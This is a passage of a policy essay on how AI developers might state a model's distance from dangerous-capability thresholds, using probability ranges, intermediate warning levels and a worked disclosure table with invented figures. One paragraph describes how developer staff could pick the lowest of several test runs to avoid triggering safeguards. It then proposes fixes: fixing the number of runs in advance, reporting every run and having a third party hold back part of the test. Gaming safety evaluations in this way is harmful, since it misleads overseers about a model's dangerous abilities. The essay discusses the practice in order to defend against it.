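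An early draft of the EU's Code of Practice would have required signatories to define their risk tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale" where possible. If they had done so, readers could have compared Google's distance from a threshold with OpenAI's. The final Code sets no common unit for its safety margin, though the estimated dates it requires would share one.

Even with clearer thresholds, readers need to see how a test result led to a verdict. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines safety documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and argues that readers should be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, and from there to the safeguards and the remaining risk. If a step is missing, readers get only a summary of the company's judgement. Researchers who checked 2025 reports against the STREAM criteria found many such gaps.

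A developer can connect its test results to its verdict by stating in advance what result would change that verdict. Anthropic's cut-offs partly do this for individual tests, but not for the overall judgement. Mythos 5.1 passed automated tests for novel weapons, and Anthropic still put the model below the threshold because of weaknesses that reviewers had noticed. To know what would reverse the verdict, readers would need to know how many of those weaknesses must disappear, and how completely. Google lists the key assumptions behind its assessment of whether people could lose control of Argon. A similar list for biology, with a result that would overturn each assumption, would make the biology verdict easier to challenge.

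### For and against a number

Critics of explicit numbers worry about false precision, because nobody knows enough to say that a model is "7.3 months from the threshold". Developers can address this by rounding and giving a range. Anthropic has already published wide ranges for a quantity harder to estimate than distance, the risk that a well-resourced group will create and use a new biological weapon.

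According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the chance that a given actor makes an attempt at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. With ten such actors, the total would be between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range that Mowshowitz cites. The top of that range is 400 times the bottom.

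Publishing the components also made the disagreement specific. Mowshowitz thinks the figure for use is far too low, asks how many actors there are, and doubts that large states would attempt such a weapon so rarely if they expected to succeed. If the top figure for use were 60% instead of 20%, the top of the total range would rise from 1 in 50 to 3 in 50. If Anthropic had published only the word "unlikely", Mowshowitz could not have identified which component to dispute.

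Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for treating 1 in 50 as the high end of its range when the company was unsure of the whole model that produced the range. Readers tend to take the top of a published range as the worst that could happen, even if the range covers only the uncertainty its authors thought of. Anyone publishing a distance estimate needs to state plainly which doubts its range leaves out.

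A more serious objection is that tests can become targets. If a developer announces that a score of 85% on a test will trigger costly safeguards, its staff have a reason to want a lower score, and they can get one without cheating. Suppose a model would succeed at 86% of all such tasks, and the test contains a random sample of 200. The model will score below 85% about a third of the time. If staff run three fresh samples and find a good reason to prefer the lowest score, the chance of a result below 85% rises to about 70%.

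Keeping the cut-off secret from the public wouldn't prevent this, because the people with the incentive are inside the company and know the cut-off. It would only stop outsiders from noticing. The developer can protect against it better by fixing the number of runs in advance, reporting all of them, and having someone else hold back part of the test. The developer should also use several kinds of evidence, so that one convenient result doesn't determine the conclusion.

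The case for stating numbers seems stronger than the case against, provided that they come with ranges and aren't the only basis for a decision. A phrase such as "well below" also depends on an estimate, and a reader who can't see that estimate can't correct it. A series of numerical estimates can also be checked against later evidence. If a developer gives each of twenty models a 10% chance of having crossed a threshold, and later evidence shows that eight had, its estimates were too low. Twenty statements that a model "does not appear to reach" a threshold would be much harder to score.

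### Intermediate warning levels

A developer can keep a yes-or-no policy and still tell readers roughly how close a model is to the threshold by adding levels below it. Pistillo credits the call for more risk levels to Anderson-Samways and colleagues, who compared company policies with government guidance in 2024. Pistillo proposes a version based on "precursory capabilities", the components of a dangerous ability that models are likely to acquire before the full ability. Standards bodies such as ISO would maintain a common list of these capabilities, and the Frontier Model Forum could build preliminary agreement among developers.

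In biology, for example, such a list might include correcting a faulty laboratory protocol, interpreting raw data and planning a long project. Each component would have its own test and modest safeguards. A developer could report that its model had four of seven components, and other companies could report on the same seven. The count would show movement from one release to the next, but it wouldn't be a true distance, since the last component might be harder than the other six together.

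In its policy, Anthropic says it "may be sensible" to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research, which would trigger less demanding versions of the safeguards. A threshold at 1.5 times the old pace would have given the company something definite to report in August, when it could say only that it had not yet reached twice that pace.

Extra levels help only if evaluators can tell them apart. Suppose two neighbouring levels are 0.4 apart on an ability scale, and a panel's estimate of each has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors are independent, the panel will put the two levels in the wrong order 29% of the time. If the levels are 1.0 apart, this falls to 8%. A few well-separated levels are therefore better than many close ones. Google's two biological levels may be far apart, but a reader who has only the words "significant" and "severe" can't check this.

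### A specimen statement

The following statement uses invented figures for a threshold like Anthropic's for non-novel weapons. A panel has decided, before seeing any results, how much help would count as significant.

| Part of the statement | Content |
|---|---|
| Reading of the threshold | The model significantly helps science graduates if it raises the share who complete a harmless laboratory exercise by 15 percentage points over internet search |
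| Unit and estimate | Percentage points of completion; the model adds 5, which is 10 short of the bar |
| Range | The gain could be anywhere from −1.5 to 11.5 points (95% interval), and the panel's own range for the bar runs from 7 to 23 |
| Probability of a crossing | About 9%, after an allowance of 3 points for ability that the trial missed |
| Evidence | A randomised trial in which 20 of 200 graduates succeeded with internet search and 30 of 200 succeeded with a version of the model without safeguards |
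| Result that would reverse the verdict | At least 37 successes with the model, with the control group unchanged |
| Expiry | Six months, or sooner if new tools make the model more useful in the laboratory |

The probability is calculated from the other rows. The trial has a standard error of 3.3 points and the panel's placement of the bar has a standard deviation of 4, which combine to 5.2 (√(3.3² + 4²)). With the 3-point allowance for missed ability, the model's estimated gain is 8 points, which is 7 points or 1.35 standard deviations below the bar. That gives a probability of about 9%. Without the allowance, it would be about 3%. A critic who thinks the developer has missed more than 3 points can therefore dispute that specific assumption.

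The reversal point depends on how much risk the developer will accept. Here, the developer has promised to apply the safeguards if the probability reaches 25%. The probability would be 22% with 36 successes and just over 25% with 37. Seven more successes among 200 people would therefore change the decision, but readers could not tell this from the phrase "does not reach the threshold".

Readers can also substitute their own interpretation of the threshold. Someone who counts any gain of 5 points as significant can keep the trial result and the allowance, and will find about an 82% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. The developer and this reader would then know that they disagree about the meaning of "significant", not about the model.

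Supporting such a statement with a 400-person trial would cost about $5 million, based on the cost per participant in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. A developer could reasonably run a trial that size once per generation of models, and use cheaper tests in between to decide whether the next model is different enough to need another.
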